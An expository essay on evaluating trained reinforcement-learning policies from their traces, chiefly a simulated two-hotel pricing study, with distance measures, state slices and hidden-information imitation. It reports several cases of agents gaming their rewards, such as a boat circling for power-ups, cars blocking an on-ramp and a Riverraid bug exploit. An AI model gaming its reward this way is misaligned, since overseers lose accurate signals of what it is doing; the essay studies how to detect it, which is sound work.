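# Checking from its behaviour whether a trained policy follows the intended strategy

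## Why a high reward does not show what a policy is doing

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, or agent, observes a situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the step. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A policy may fix one action for each observation or give each action a probability. Engineers write some policies by hand, and training produces others by shifting the agent towards behaviour that has earned more reward. A *trace* is the step-by-step record of what the agent observed, did and caused. The *aggregate reward* is the sum or average of the rewards over many steps. Developers use it to train policies and often to judge them.

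Designers choose a reward because they expect it to produce a particular way of acting, the *intended strategy*. A trained policy can get a high reward without following that strategy. One common check is to compare the policy with a *reference policy*, one whose behaviour somebody already trusts, such as a standard model of human driving or a revenue manager's pricing rule.

### Reward as a weighted sum

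The gap between earning and acting is partly plain arithmetic. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the return of a policy π under a reward function R as

$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where s and a are the state and the action at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *occupancy measure* of the policy is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with the same discounting:

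$$\mu_{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

Putting the two together gives

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Expected reward is therefore a weighted sum. The reward function gives a value for each pair of state and action, the policy determines the weights, and many sets of weights produce the same total. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) represents policies as points in a space of visit counts, with contour lines joining points of equal reward. In an environment with ten states and seven actions, that space has sixty dimensions (ten times six), and fixing the total reward removes one of them. For example, an agent that can walk round either side of an obstacle gets the same reward both ways, although the visit counts differ.

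A high reward can be more informative than a middling one. Total reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so its maximum lies on the boundary of the set of possible occupancy measures, and sometimes a single policy attains it. But developers rarely know what the maximum is, and as Skalse and colleagues point out, the policies within any fixed margin of it still fill a region with volume. Even reaching the exact maximum doesn't show that a policy follows the intended strategy if the reward was badly chosen.

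Summing rewards into a single total discards the information about which actions a policy took in which states. A policy's occupancy measure, which counts how often it takes each action in each state, keeps that information. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, cite a proof that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, which can be recovered by dividing the count for each state and action by the total count for that state. Two policies that act differently in states they visit must therefore have different occupancy measures, even if their total rewards are equal. An evaluator can estimate these measures from sampled traces.

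### Two hotels with the same revenue

A hypothetical hotel has 100 rooms to sell for one night, and a pricing agent posts one price a day over a 30-day selling season. The table shows how two agents might sell the rooms.

| Price | Agent that holds its rates: days posted | Rooms sold | Agent that sells out cheaply: days posted | Rooms sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 47 |
| 120 | 12 | 30 | 15 | 51 |
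| 140 | 9 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 77 | 30 | 98 |

The first agent sells 77 rooms at an average price of about 140.5, and the second sells 98 at about 110.4. Each takes in 10,820, or 108.2 per available room. Weighting the daily revenue at each price by the share of days at that price, without discounting, gives 360.7 a day for both. Reward depends on the state as well as the action, so a price of 120 brings in 300 a day for the first agent, which posts it on slow days, and 408 for the second, which posts it on busy days.

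Hotels have standard figures for breaking down such a total. *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) studies the problem in a hotel simulator and reports revenue per available room alongside occupancy (the share of rooms sold) and the average daily rate (revenue per room sold). Revenue per available room is the product of the other two, so 0.77 × 140.5 and 0.98 × 110.4 both give about 108.2. An owner who looks only at revenue per available room cannot tell whether a hotel kept rooms back for late, better-paying guests or filled up early at a discount.

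### Degenerate strategies, reward hacking and honest surprises

If the owner wanted an agent that holds its rates, selling out cheaply is a *degenerate strategy*, meaning one that earns acceptable reward but lacks what the intended strategy was meant to have. *Reward hacking* is a stronger claim, that the policy scores well on the measured reward (the proxy) without achieving what that reward was meant to measure (the true reward). In a much-cited case, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

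Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but its proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

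That result concerns reward functions, but an evaluator usually has to judge a particular policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability alone does not determine whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. Laidlaw and colleagues offer a test that applies directly to a policy. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, since otherwise it is not a reasonable proxy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulator, average speed is the proxy for short commutes, and the optimised cars block a motorway on-ramp so that the traffic already on the motorway flows freely. True reward falls from about −2,280 under simulated human driving to about −57,380.

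In the hotel example, the result of the same test depends heavily on the true reward. If cleaning costs 20 for every occupied room, the agent that holds its rates nets 9,280 and the cheap one nets 8,860. With the first as the reference policy, and provided revenue tracks profit under it, the second has hacked its reward. If there is no cleaning cost but each guest spends 10 at the bar, the cheap agent comes out ahead by 210 and the owner should be pleased with it, even though both agents behave exactly as before.

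Measured reward can also stay constant while true reward falls. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards, and in five cases the true reward dropped. In one traffic experiment, they varied how finely a policy could adjust a car's acceleration. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the measured reward roughly constant, so someone monitoring only the measured reward would have missed the drop.

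Plain incompetence is a different failure and often easier to spot. A pricing agent that sells 60 of 100 rooms at 120 earns 72 per available room, and the problem is already visible in the aggregate reward. Laidlaw and colleagues stress that mediocre results need not be hacking, so their definition needs a threshold. A harder case is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy competently pursues a goal but earns little true reward. A confused agent could earn the same low score, so evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal has to come from its behaviour.

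A policy can also earn high reward through a strategy that is unexpected but not objectionable. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid, where a plane flies along a river, for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks generally learned to manoeuvre better. They shot less, survived longer and also gained points in the ordinary game score, because the plane kept passing checkpoints. Some agents instead earned high reward by using a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulation runs on. A replay easily distinguishes this from skilful dodging, but the measured reward does not.

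Surprise is therefore a poor criterion, and whether a strategy is "intended" depends on the standard used to judge it. Pan and colleagues compared two policies in a simulated epidemic. The larger policy imposed social distancing earlier than the smaller one, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This is good policy judged by public health and economic activity, but it is reward hacking judged by their true reward, which also counted the political cost of restrictions without visible illness.

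The standard can be a reference policy, an explicit rule ("never block the on-ramp") or a human judgement of the individual case, and each has drawbacks. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails*, warn that an agent trained to match a biased or collusive benchmark will preserve the flaw. A rule covers only the cases its author thought of. Human judgement matters most where the goal was never fully written down, as is usual with language models. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as a lossy version of what the user wants, and counts it as reward hacking when an agent follows the prompt literally but violates the intent.

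### Measuring how far apart two policies are

An evaluator who has a reference policy can measure how far the trained policy differs from it. The simplest way is to compare their *action distributions*, which are how often each policy takes each action. For the prices 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180, the agent that holds its rates has shares P = (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the agent that sets low prices has Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0).

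The *L1 distance* adds up the absolute differences:

$$L_1(P,Q)=\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)| = 0.5+0.1+0.3+0.2+0.1=1.2.$$

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. Half of it is the share of days on which one of the hotels would have to change its price for the two distributions to match, here 60%.

The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, using the first one as weights:

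$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence depends on the order in which the two policies are compared. Suppose an agent posts a low price on 90% of days and a high one on 10%, while the reference policy posts each on half of the days. The divergence of the agent from the reference is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With the roles swapped, it is about 0.51. KL divergence can also be infinite, as Nielsen (2019) notes in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*. For the two hotels it is infinite in both directions, since each posts prices that the other never does. That makes it awkward for reporting how much two policies differ, but developers often use it as a penalty during training. Zhu and Chang, for instance, subtract from the reward a multiple of the divergence between the agent's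 price probabilities and a learned reference distribution, which penalises the agent for favouring prices that the reference seldom uses.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

Here M = (0.25, 0.45, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05). The two terms are ½ × 0.369 and ½ × 0.399, so the divergence is about 0.38. It is symmetric and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

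None of the three formulas accounts for how similar two actions are. Raising the price from 100 to 120 on a tenth of the days changes the distribution by an L1 distance of 0.2, and so does raising it to 180 on those days, even though the second increase is four times as large. Two policies can also be close in their actions but produce very different outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in simulated diabetes care, where a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference stays close to it in its actions, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Applying the same formulas to occupancy measures would detect this difference, because occupancy measures record the states the patient reaches.

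### Three questions about a trace

The distances above compare how often each action occurs, but two agents can have the same action distribution and take those actions in different situations. Suppose two agents each charge 120 on half the days and 160 on the other half. One charges 160 when few rooms are left, and the other does so when many are left. The L1 distance between their overall action distributions is still 0.

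To see how the actions depend on the situation, the evaluator sorts the trace into *state slices*, such as "few rooms left", and compares the agents within each one. In the "few rooms left" slice, the two agents just described have an L1 distance of 2, the largest possible. For a policy to pass, Zhu and Chang require the gap in outcome to be below one tolerance and the distance between trace distributions to be below another in every chosen slice. They leave the tolerances to domain experts.

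A record of a policy's behaviour may not show what the policy would do if something changed. If a rival hotel posts 140 every day of the season and the agent does the same, the agent's policy may be "always post 140", "post whatever the rival posted yesterday", or "post 140, but if the rival goes lower, drop to 100 for a week". All three can leave the same trace, and no distance computed from that trace can distinguish them. Recovering the policy from its occupancy measure also fails, because the calculation divides zero by zero for any state the agent never visited.

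This third question needs an experiment. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining, and places "What happens if we double the price?" under doing. Sales data alone cannot answer it, however much there is, because customers may react to the new price differently from how they reacted to past price rises. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models, observational data does not determine the effects of interventions. Pearl says some of these effects can be calculated from observational data, but only with assumptions about what causes what. In the hotel example, those assumptions would have to include how the agent responds to a price cut, which is the thing in doubt.

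An evaluator with a copy of the policy can find out more than an economist who has only past prices, because the evaluator can switch learning off, lower the rival's price to 120 and record the price the agent posts the next day.

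## Comparing a pricing agent's prices with a competitor's

Hotels publish their prices, so one of the easiest checks on a pricing agent is to compare its prices with a competitor's. Zhu and Chang studied this check in a simulated market with two hotels. Each hotel has 100 rooms to sell over a 30-day season, and every day it posts one of seven prices, from 100 to 220 in steps of 20. Each guest then books one of the hotels or neither.

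One hotel, the learner, trains by reinforcement learning. The other, the rival, follows a fixed rule of the kind a revenue manager might write. The rule calculates the price that should bring in the most revenue that day and sets a minimum price, which rises when rooms sell ahead of a target curve so that some remain for later guests. The rival's price therefore depends on the days left, the state of the market and its own unsold rooms. The learner's inputs are the date, the state of the market and its own unsold rooms. In some versions they also include the rival's last three prices, but they never include the rival's unsold rooms.

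The rival doesn't learn, but its prices react to the learner's. If the learner cuts its price, guests switch hotels, the rival's rooms sell more slowly, and its rule posts lower prices. This complicates any comparison between the two hotels.

### From revenue down to single situations

The learner's reward for a day is its takings divided by its 100 rooms. Over a season these rewards add up to revenue per available room, or RevPAR, which is occupancy times the average daily rate. *What is Revenue per Available Room (RevPAR)?*, by the data company CoStar, calls it the industry's "gold standard". *RevPAR (Revenue per Available Room)*, by Spain's statistics institute, INE, defines it the same way and counts only income from accommodation, which leaves out the bar and the restaurant.

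Over many seasons, the rate in this product should be total revenue divided by total rooms sold, not the plain average of the daily rates. Suppose a hotel sells 50 of its 100 rooms at 160 in one season and all 100 at 100 in the next. Mean RevPAR is 90 and mean occupancy is 75%. The plain average of the two rates is 130, which gives 0.75 × 130 = 97.5. Dividing total revenue by total rooms sold gives a rate of 120, and 0.75 × 120 gives the correct 90.

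Zhu and Chang first compare revenue per available room (RevPAR) and its two components, occupancy and average rate. They then compare how often each hotel posts each price, using the L1 distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. An average rate of 140 can come from posting 140 every day or from a mixture of 100s and 180s, and only the price distribution shows the difference. They repeat the comparison for four combinations of early or late in the season and many or few rooms left. They also train most agents ten times from different random starting points, because reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies under identical settings.

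These measurements belong to a five-step protocol, which Zhu and Chang intend for other domains too:

1. State what the reference policy is supposed to preserve besides the score. For the hotels this is rate discipline, meaning that the hotel holds its prices up and keeps rooms for later guests.
2. Write down what the agent will observe in use and what will stay hidden from it, so that nobody grades it against information it cannot have.
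3. Choose the trace diagnostics by working out how an agent could earn the score in the wrong way.
4. Find the cause of a failure before repairing it, by testing possible causes separately. Candidates include a weak training algorithm, missing memory and hidden information.
5. Weaken or remove the reference signal (here, the rival's prices) and test whether the learned behaviour lasts.

In symbols, the pass condition is as follows. Let π be the trained policy, B the reference policy and r the information available in use. Let z be a trace variable such as price or remaining stock, c a state slice, and D a distance between distributions. Then π passes if

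$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,r}[\text{RevPAR}]-\mathbb{E}_{B,r}[\text{RevPAR}]\,\big|\le\epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

and, for every chosen z and c,

$$D\big(P_\pi(z\mid c,r),\,P_B(z\mid c,r)\big)\le\epsilon_z .$$

The same distance must also be small over all situations together. Evaluators can't use this condition to pass or fail a policy until the tolerances ε have values. An evaluator who sets them after seeing the results can pass or fail almost any borderline policy.

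### What agents trained only on revenue did

In the first experiments, the learner used deep Q-learning, which estimates how much each price will eventually earn and posts the price with the highest estimate. One agent ended up charging 100 every day, which filled 98% of its rooms and earned 98.3 per available room. With more exploration (trying more random prices during training), the learner earned about 104 per available room, with 95% occupancy at an average rate of 109. In a normal market, the rival fills about 77% of its rooms at about 141 and earns about 108 per available room.

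The agent that explored more is the better example of why the components matter. Its RevPAR is only about 4% below normal, which an owner might blame on a slow season, but its occupancy is 18 percentage points higher and its room rate is 32 lower.

Giving the learner a forecast of the rival's price as an extra input did not solve the problem, which isn't very surprising because the forecast left the reward unchanged. Penalizing the learner for undercutting the rival worked much better. The learner then earned 107.73 against the rival's 107.12, and the L1 distance between their price distributions was 0.0459, so changing the price on about 2.3% of days would make the distributions match. However, the penalty addresses a failure the designer already knew about, and it would not prevent an unexpected shortcut that involved high prices.

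Deep Q-learning might have been too weak, so Zhu and Chang tried three versions of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm. One version had a memory of earlier days. In another, the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward during training had access to the rival's hidden information, but the pricing policy did not. The table compares these agents with a repaired agent, which was trained with an extra term that keeps its prices close to the rival's price distribution.

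| Learner | RevPAR: learner / rival | Occupancy: learner / rival | Average rate: learner / rival | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 93.6 / 106.9 | 73.4% / 79.6% | 127.7 / 134.2 | 0.46 |
| PPO with memory | 95.0 / 101.2 | 77.9% / 76.8% | 122.3 / 131.8 | 0.54 |
| PPO with hidden information in training | 94.5 / 110.2 | 73.8% / 80.0% | 128.3 / 137.7 | 0.66 |
| Repaired agent | 108.1 / 107.9 | 77.1% / 76.8% | 140.3 / 140.6 | 0.02 |

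### Whether revenue alone would have caught them

Zhu and Chang's main claim is that a policy's revenue can look right while its pricing is wrong. The PPO agents are weak evidence for this because their revenue looks wrong too. Plain PPO earned 12.5% less than the rival. CoStar describes a standard index that divides a hotel's revenue per available room (RevPAR) by that of its competitors and multiplies by 100. The three PPO agents would score 87, 94 and 86, so an owner who checked this index would have noticed a problem.

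The details look more like poor training than reward hacking. Plain PPO sold fewer rooms than the rival, and at lower prices. It posted the lowest price, 100, on 13% of days, but it also posted 220, a price the rival almost never uses, on 4% of days. The reward in this simulator is RevPAR itself, so these agents did badly on the measure they were trained to maximise.

A policy that simply charges 120 every day would probably have beaten all three. Zhu and Chang (2026) ran one in the same kind of hotel simulator for a follow-up paper, *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, and it earned 102.75. The margin is more than seven points, although the two sets of runs aren't strictly comparable.

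The agent with the undercutting penalty is an actual example of a difference that revenue doesn't reveal, though the difference is small. The follow-up has an example with a larger difference. Its policy was a table that gives a price for each combination of date, stock and market condition, and various programs edited the table to make it resemble the rival's rule. The programs were given summaries of how the table's price distribution differed from the rule's in twelve broad groups of situations, such as early dates with low stock in a weak market. They were not given the rule, its price in any particular situation, or any revenue figures. Zhu and Chang then tested each finished table on 5,000 new seasons.

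| Policy | RevPAR | L1, all seasons pooled | L1, averaged over seasons | L1, in the rule's own situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rule | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 every day | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Summaries converted directly into prices | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Edits by a language model | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Edits by tree search | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
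| Edits by guided search | 99.70 | 0.074 | 0.746 | 0.422 |

The table converted directly from the summaries earned within 0.8% of the reference rule's revenue, but its pooled L1 distance was 0.485, slightly more than plain PPO's. It sold 80% of its rooms at an average of 134.5, while the rule sold 77% at 141.3. So two policies can earn similar revenue with very different prices. However, the table was not trained on revenue, so this result is not evidence that training on revenue tends to produce such policies. An ordinary hotel report would also show that the table's average rate was 5% lower than the rule's, without any analysis of price distributions.

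Theory also gives a reason to expect revenue to be an insensitive test. *Optimal Dynamic Pricing of Inventories with Stochastic Demand over Finite Horizons* (Gallego and van Ryzin, 1994) analyses a seller with a fixed stock and a deadline. In its basic model, a single price throughout would be best if demand were perfectly predictable. When demand fluctuates randomly, adjusting the price as stock runs down raises revenue, but the gain is small and becomes negligible relative to total revenue as expected sales grow. The result assumes that the seller knows how demand depends on price and can choose any price. Gallego and van Ryzin think varying prices raises revenue more when demand shifts and the seller has only a few set prices, which is closer to the situation of the simulated hotels. They cite American Airlines, which credited such methods with a 5% rise in revenue.

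In *Dynamic Pricing (and Assortment) under a Static Calendar*, Ma, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2018) used sales data from a consumer goods company that fixes its prices a year in advance. For products with moderate starting stock, their fixed calendars earned at most 1% less revenue than the best possible dynamic pricing when demand was steady, and at most 4% less when it varied. A fixed calendar cannot respond to how much stock is left, so an agent could come within a few per cent of the best revenue while ignoring how many rooms it has left, which is the main thing the competitor's rule is supposed to take into account.

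The two search methods in the table fail in the opposite direction. Guided search matched the rule's pooled price distribution almost exactly, with an L1 distance of 0.074, but earned 8% less. It posted each price about as often as the rule did, but in the wrong situations. Zhu and Chang confirmed that the situations matter by giving the language model real summaries attached to the wrong regions. The resulting table had a pooled L1 distance of 0.294, close to the 0.266 from correct summaries, but its RevPAR fell to 94.30.

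### When the rival's prices move too

In the two-hotel experiments, the learner's prices are compared with the rival's prices from the same season, which depend partly on what the learner does. The rival used the same pricing rule each time, but its average rate was 140.6 against the repaired agent, 134.2 against plain PPO and 131.8 against PPO with memory. When the learner takes guests from the rival, the rival has more unsold rooms, and its rule lowers its prices.

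Comparing a learner with the rival in its own market understates the learner's shortfall if it also lowers the rival's earnings. PPO with memory earned 6.2 less than the rival it competed against, but 12.9 less than the 107.9 that the rival earns when competing against the repaired agent. The second shortfall is about twice the first.

The clearest example is a PPO agent with an extra training term that rewards it for giving high probability to the prices the rival posted. Zhu and Chang found that a strong version of this term reduced the L1 distance to 0.0254. The learner earned 98.8 and the rival 98.5, so the industry index would be 100. But both hotels earned almost 9% less than they did with the repaired agent in the market, and the rival's average rate fell to 129.5. The agent still looks excellent when the two hotels are compared with each other, because they declined together.

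In a simulator, a fairly simple remedy is to run the reference rule separately on the same simulated seasons and keep its results fixed. The follow-up does this, so its benchmark of 108.75 stays the same whichever policy is being tested. A real hotel cannot rerun its season, but prices from before the agent went live, or from towns where it doesn't operate, might serve as a rough substitute, although demand may differ there for other reasons.

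The follow-up also calculates the price the tested policy would post in each situation that the reference rule reached in its own seasons, so every policy faces the same situations. The results, in the last column of the table, show why this measure is not enough on its own. Tree search scores 0.328, far better than most of the others, but loses 9% of revenue. The language model's table scores 1.197, slightly worse than charging 120 every day, yet its revenue is within 0.3% of the rule's.

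One likely reason is that a policy that sells rooms at a different pace from the reference rule soon reaches different situations. Its prices in situations it never reaches don't affect its revenue, while a few bad prices early on can lead it into situations the reference rule seldom reaches. Zhu and Chang treat this distance as a stress test to read alongside revenue, which seems right.

### Good averages and bad slices

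Averaging over situations can also hide a local failure. Zhu and Chang trained a "student" to price like the repaired agent without seeing the rival's prices. The table gives the L1 distance between each agent and the rival.

| Situation | Repaired agent | Student |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 0.0194 | 0.0236 |
| Early, many rooms left | 0.0274 | 0.0240 |
| Early, few rooms left | 0.0236 | 0.0640 |
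| Late, many rooms left | 0.0300 | 0.0499 |
| Late, few rooms left | 0.0167 | 0.0235 |

Overall, the student looks about as good as the agent it learned from, but early in the season with few rooms left, its distance from the rival is 2.7 times its overall distance. The student would fail there with a tolerance of 0.05, and would narrowly pass late in the season with many rooms left, where the distance is 0.0499. It would pass everywhere with a tolerance of 0.07.

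The arithmetic explains why the overall figure is so low. If both policies spend a share w of their days in each slice, then

$$L_1(P,Q)\le\sum_c w_c\,L_1(P_c,Q_c).$$

The overall distance can't exceed the weighted average of the slice distances, and it can be much smaller, because charging too much in one slice cancels charging too little in another. Rare slices also have little effect on it. A slice that covers 5% of days can add at most 0.1, even if the two policies never post the same price there.

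The student's failure is small, since a distance of 0.0640 means that about 3% of the days in that slice would need a different price. But a larger error there would be costly, because holding back rooms is most valuable when a hotel has few rooms left and most of the season to go. Zhu and Chang tried a targeted repair, which improved one slice but made the overall match worse, and they did not adopt it.

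Pooling seasons can hide differences, just as pooling slices can. Suppose the reference charges 120 and 160 equally often in every season, while an agent charges 120 throughout half of its seasons and 160 throughout the rest. The pooled distributions are identical, but the L1 distance within each season is 1. Similarly, the language model's table had a distance of 0.266 with all seasons pooled and 0.609 when measured season by season.

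The student's overall distance in the unaltered market varied between training runs. It was 0.0198 in the main comparison, 0.0236 in the test with slices and 0.0128 in a separate retraining, so differences of about 0.01 mean little. The 0.0640 is well above that range, although a slice's figure will fluctuate more because it covers fewer days than a whole season. Zhu and Chang also compute confidence intervals across training runs, but those have their own problems.

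Picking the best of many runs can also make results look better than a typical run would. In the follow-up, the language model restarted from the flat price of 120 up to 125 times, and the attempt to keep was chosen using a separate set of seasons. The chosen table earned 105.50 with 5 attempts and 108.47 with 100 or more. The final test used new seasons, so 108.47 is a fair estimate for that table, but it is a much weaker guide to what a single attempt would typically produce.

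### When departing from the rival pays

The pass condition is based on the assumption that the rival's behaviour is correct, and it uses the absolute difference in revenue. An agent that earned 10 more than the reference would therefore fail just as one that earned 10 less would, which is odd if the owner mainly wants money.

Zhu and Chang defend the approach by arguing that a hotel may value a pricing policy that is predictable, easy to interpret and close to a rule somebody has approved, even if revenue is the final goal. They don't claim that the rule is optimal. The defence works for an owner who has these preferences. But such an owner could often write some of them down directly, for example as a ban on selling the last 20 rooms below 140 before the final week, and check the trace for violations. Distance from the competitor's prices doesn't distinguish a breach of that ban from a harmless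 difference or an improvement.

In one experiment, Zhu and Chang tested a case where departing from the rival's prices should increase revenue. They gave the learner 120 rooms and the rival 100, so copying the rival exactly would be too cautious. An agent that only imitated the rival's prices earned 91.28 per available room, while the repaired agent, which also pursued revenue, earned 92.05. The gain of 0.764 (95% confidence interval 0.125 to 1.403) comes to about 92 per season over 120 rooms. It came from filling slightly more rooms at nearly the same rate. In paired runs, the agent's L1 distance from the rival rose by only 0.0013.

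This shows that a small departure from the reference policy's prices can raise revenue, but it doesn't settle how to judge a large departure that does the same. None of the policies in these experiments earned clearly more than the reference by pricing very differently from it. If one did, the evaluator would have to decide whether rate discipline was worth having for its own sake. Under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, an agent that earns more true reward than the reference policy is not reward hacking. The evaluator's decision would then depend on whether revenue is the true reward or whether the owner also cares about, say, guests who expect stable prices.

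Evidence from real hotels gives some reason to doubt that a competitor's prices are generally a good target. *Competitive Hotel Pricing in Europe* covers more than 4,000 hotels from 2004 to 2013. Hotels that charged more than their direct competitors had higher relative RevPAR, even though they filled fewer rooms. This suggests that successful hotels often price differently from their direct competitors, but it doesn't show that raising prices would help a given hotel, since a better location or building could explain both the higher price and the higher revenue. The choice of competitors also matters. CoStar points out that a luxury hotel compared only with hotels one class below should score above 100 on the index, and that even 120 may be a poor result.

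This difficulty does not arise in the simulation because the hotels are nearly alike, except in the test with 120 rooms, so the comparison is cleaner than it would be in practice. Zhu and Chang did not calibrate the market to real bookings, and the learner faces a single rival whose rule never changes. A real hotel has several competitors, some of which may use learning agents. The reference would then keep changing during training, and Zhu and Chang suggest replacing the single fixed reference with a moving estimate or with several references at once.

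## Hidden information and why copying the likeliest action fails

The learner in the hotel simulator cannot see how many rooms its rival has left, but the rival's price depends on that number. On two days that look identical to the learner, the rival may have 60 rooms left and post 120, or 20 rooms left and post 160. Both prices follow the rival's rule, so a learner trying to copy that rule has no single correct price for what it observes.

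Zhu and Chang therefore take as the target a distribution, namely how likely the rival is to post each price given what the learner can see. Let o stand for everything the learner sees: the date, the state of the market, its own unsold rooms, its own recent bookings and the rival's last three prices. Let q be the rival's unsold rooms. The chance that the rival posts price a splits into one term for each possible stock:

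$$P(a\mid o)=\sum_q P(a\mid q,o)\,P(q\mid o).$$

The rival's rule calculates a price from the date t, the stock q and the state of the market m. Anyone who knows all three knows the price, so the first factor is 1 if the rule gives a and 0 if it gives anything else:

$$P(a\mid o)=\sum_q \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{rule}(t,q,m)=a\}\,P(q\mid o).$$

The target probability of a price is therefore the total probability of the stock levels at which the rule would post that price.

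This averaging is a general feature of imitating someone better informed. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that a learner which minimises the standard imitation error learns the average of the expert's policy over all the situations the learner cannot tell apart. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, point out that training therefore cannot reduce the imitation error to zero if the expert acts differently in two situations that look the same to the learner, and both occur with some probability. Their remedy, which a hotel can't apply to a competitor, is to train the expert from the start on information that the learner will also have.

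### A case with three prices

Suppose that, on days that look the same to the learner, the rival posts 120 with probability 0.2, 140 with probability 0.6 and 160 with probability 0.2.

A learner that always posts 140 matches the rival on 60% of those days. Its price distribution is (0, 1, 0), so its L1 distance from the rival's is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8. A learner that draws its price with the rival's probabilities matches the rival on only 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 44% of days. But over many days it posts each price as often as the rival does, so the L1 distance is 0.

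The same holds for any probabilities p. Always choosing the most likely action (*argmax*) is right with probability max p and has an L1 distance of 2(1 − max p) from p. Sampling from p is right with probability Σp², which is never larger than max p, and has a distance of 0. So whenever several prices are possible, argmax is at least as accurate as sampling day by day but matches the overall distribution less closely.

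Sampling gives the learner no information about the rival's stock, so on a day when the rival posts 160 because it is nearly full, the learner still posts 160 only one time in five. Matching the rival's shares doesn't even require randomising. *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data* (2025) includes a method that converts the predicted shares of human actions directly into whole-number counts. A hotel could likewise post 120 on 6 days of a 30-day season, 140 on 18 and 160 on 6. Its shares would match the rival's exactly, even if the high prices fell on arbitrary days.

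### What happened in the simulator

Zhu and Chang trained a model to predict the rival's price from the learner's observations, then turned its predictions into prices in both ways. They tested each version on 10,000 seasons from each of five random starting points. The sampling version sharpened the predicted probabilities very slightly.

| How the learner picks a price | Days on which it matches the rival | Learner's RevPAR minus rival's | Learner's occupancy minus rival's | L1 distance |
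|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest price | 78.14% | +1.841 | +1.62 points | 0.0323 |
| Sampled price | 69.50% | +0.221 | +0.36 points | 0.0183 |

The sampling version is about as accurate as the theory predicts. When a learner samples from a set of probabilities, its expected accuracy is the average probability it gives to the price the rival actually posts. That average was 69.26% in other runs, where the repaired agent set the learner's prices.

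This result is rather weak evidence that argmax copying damages a pricing policy. The version with the better match had the lower accuracy, as in the three-price case, but both versions' distances are tiny compared with plain PPO's 0.46. The 0.014 gap between them is not much larger than the variation between training runs of the student agent. The argmax version also earned 1.84 more per available room, which an owner might well prefer.

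### Testing the explanation

If hidden stock is the reason the learner can't do better, days that look alike to the learner should show several different rival prices. Zhu and Chang checked this on 300,000 simulated days priced by the repaired agent. They grouped days from the same three-day period that had similar own stock, market conditions and previous sales, and exactly the same last three rival prices. This gave 1,951 groups of at least 30 days, covering 61% of all days. In 95% of the groups, the rival posted at least two different prices. In 85%, at least two prices each appeared on 5% or more of the group's days.

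On average, the most likely price in a group accounted for 76.75% of its days. By the formula above, a learner that always posted that price would have an average L1 distance within the groups of 2 × (1 − 0.7675), or about 0.47. That is more than ten times the pooled figure of 0.0323, in which errors from different groups largely cancel.

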